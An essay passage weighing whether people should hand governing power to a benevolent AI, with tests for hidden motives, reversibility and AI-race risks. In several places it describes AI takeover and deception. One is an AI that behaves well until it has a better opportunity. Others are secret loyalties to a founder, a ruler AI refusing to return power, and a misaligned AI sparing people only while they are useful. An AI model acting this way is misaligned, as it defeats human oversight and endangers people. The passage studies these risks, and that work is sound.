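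Life under such a group could be worse than under a kind AI ruler, since people can be vengeful or sadistic and obedient machines would do whatever they were told. But human rulers grow old, quarrel with their allies and usually care about some other people. Comparing an AI ruler that is assumed to be kind with a dictator who might be anyone is also unfair, because nobody would know for certain before a handover which kind of AI they had.

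| Who rules | Who could remove the ruler | What protects people | What could go badly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| An elected human government | Voters, courts and, in the last resort, rebels | The government's need for consent and cooperation | Voters or officials support something terrible |
| A few people with obedient AI | Perhaps rivals inside the group | The group's goodwill | Nobody refuses a cruel order |
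| An AI that voters can dismiss | Voters, while they can enforce the result | The vote and the AI's goodwill | People lose the skill or the means to dismiss it |
| A benevolent AI nobody can remove | Nobody | The AI's goodwill and judgement | A hidden flaw, or a later change in its goals |

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that people don't have to choose between takeover and dictatorship. An AI aligned to one group can ignore everyone else, but a group that includes every being whose interests matter morally leaves nobody out. This is difficult in practice because the techniques that make models follow their makers' wishes also work for bad wishes. A little further training can remove the safeguards from current models, so anyone who obtained such a system might be able to turn it to their own purposes.

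An AI aligned to everyone would also have to decide what to do when people's interests conflict. If it refused to take orders from any particular group, it would be acting on its own judgement and would begin to resemble a ruler itself. Building AI that no dictator can use therefore partly conflicts with building AI that people can always overrule. Designers could reduce this conflict by giving several independent institutions the power to correct the AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* makes a similar proposal to share access to powerful systems among several parties.

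Competition between countries could make both bad outcomes more likely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the winner of a race to superintelligence could impose a hierarchy on the world's states. If people lost control of the system, it "might itself become the hierarchy". A race would also encourage governments and companies to cut safety work, leaving less time to find out what kind of ruler they were creating.

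### What people would have to check first

Bentham's Bulldog doesn't think today's systems are ready. Before people give AI most of the critical decisions, he wants to see:

- strong evidence that the AI has no hidden motives
- skill at moral philosophy and a real interest in getting it right
- a willingness to change its values in response to good reasons
- preferences that otherwise stay consistent over time
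- intelligence far beyond that of humans
- good results in less important roles, such as running a company, followed by a period of joint decisions with people

Current models fail the fourth test because their rankings of human lives can change when they write an essay instead of answering a question. Later systems might pass it, but it would still be hard to check whether they pass the first two.

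Bentham's Bulldog suggests looking for hidden motives by watching whether an AI stays friendly when it could gain by misbehaving, and by studying its internal workings. An AI that was waiting for a better opportunity would pass the first check. The second depends on tools that can reliably read a system's motives. Inspectors would also have to look for secret loyalties, because an AI that served one company's founder might behave like an impartial public servant until he gave an order.

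Moral skill is harder still to test. Examiners can mark a mathematics paper because they know what a correct proof looks like, but philosophers disagree about basic questions in ethics. Bentham's Bulldog suggests surveying professional philosophers and designing tests of philosophical ability. He also expects a good candidate to hold some moral views that people reject. A wise AI would then look rather like a misaligned one. If an AI said that humanity should give up most of its farmland for the sake of wild animals, people would have no easy way to tell whether it had discovered a moral truth or its training had gone wrong.

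Forethought's summary of a podcast interview with Adelstein mentions another method, training several AI systems with different standards of reasoning and seeing whether they reach the same conclusions. In his essay, he suggests that governments could hand over power only if leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed on the plan. But companies train their models on much of the same text with similar methods, so the models may share the same mistakes, which would make their agreement less reassuring. The interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, doubted that having AI systems repeatedly evaluate themselves would work well enough.

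### Why a mistake might last

A government can recover from a bad policy if somebody notices the harm, has the power to change course and knows what to do instead. AI rule could remove all three conditions. The ruler might control the information people receive, people couldn't overrule it, and after several generations few of them might know how to run a power grid or a court.

Bentham's Bulldog replies that leaving power with humans can be irreversible too, since people have kept harmful institutions for centuries. But humans in power can still hand it to an AI later, whereas they could take it back from an AI ruler only if the ruler agreed. A kind AI might agree, but an unkind one would refuse, and that is when people would most need to take power back.

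He therefore suggests that an early handover should include a legal process for people to retake control. The podcast also discusses the opposite choice, which is to "tie ourselves to the mast", like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens, so that people couldn't take power back in a moment of folly. To keep a handover reversible, people would need weapons, computers and communications that the AI couldn't disable, as well as a law, and they would have to keep practising the work of government.

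Small yearly risks also add up when a ruler is permanent. Suppose an AI ruler starts out benevolent but has a 0.1% chance each year of losing that benevolence, through a fault, an attack or a mistaken argument that it finds convincing. The chance that this happens is about 10% within a century and about 63% within a thousand years. Human governments go bad far more often, but people have been able to replace them.

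Bentham's Bulldog expects people to know within 500 years whether they have solved alignment, because they will be dead if they haven't. Survival would be weaker evidence of alignment than he suggests. In *AI 2027*, the misaligned Consensus-1 lets people live only until they get in the way of its building, but a ruler with less need of their land might spare them for centuries. A gradual handover would give better evidence at each stage, if people could still stop after a bad result. The only step they couldn't test this way is the last, when they give up the power to stop.
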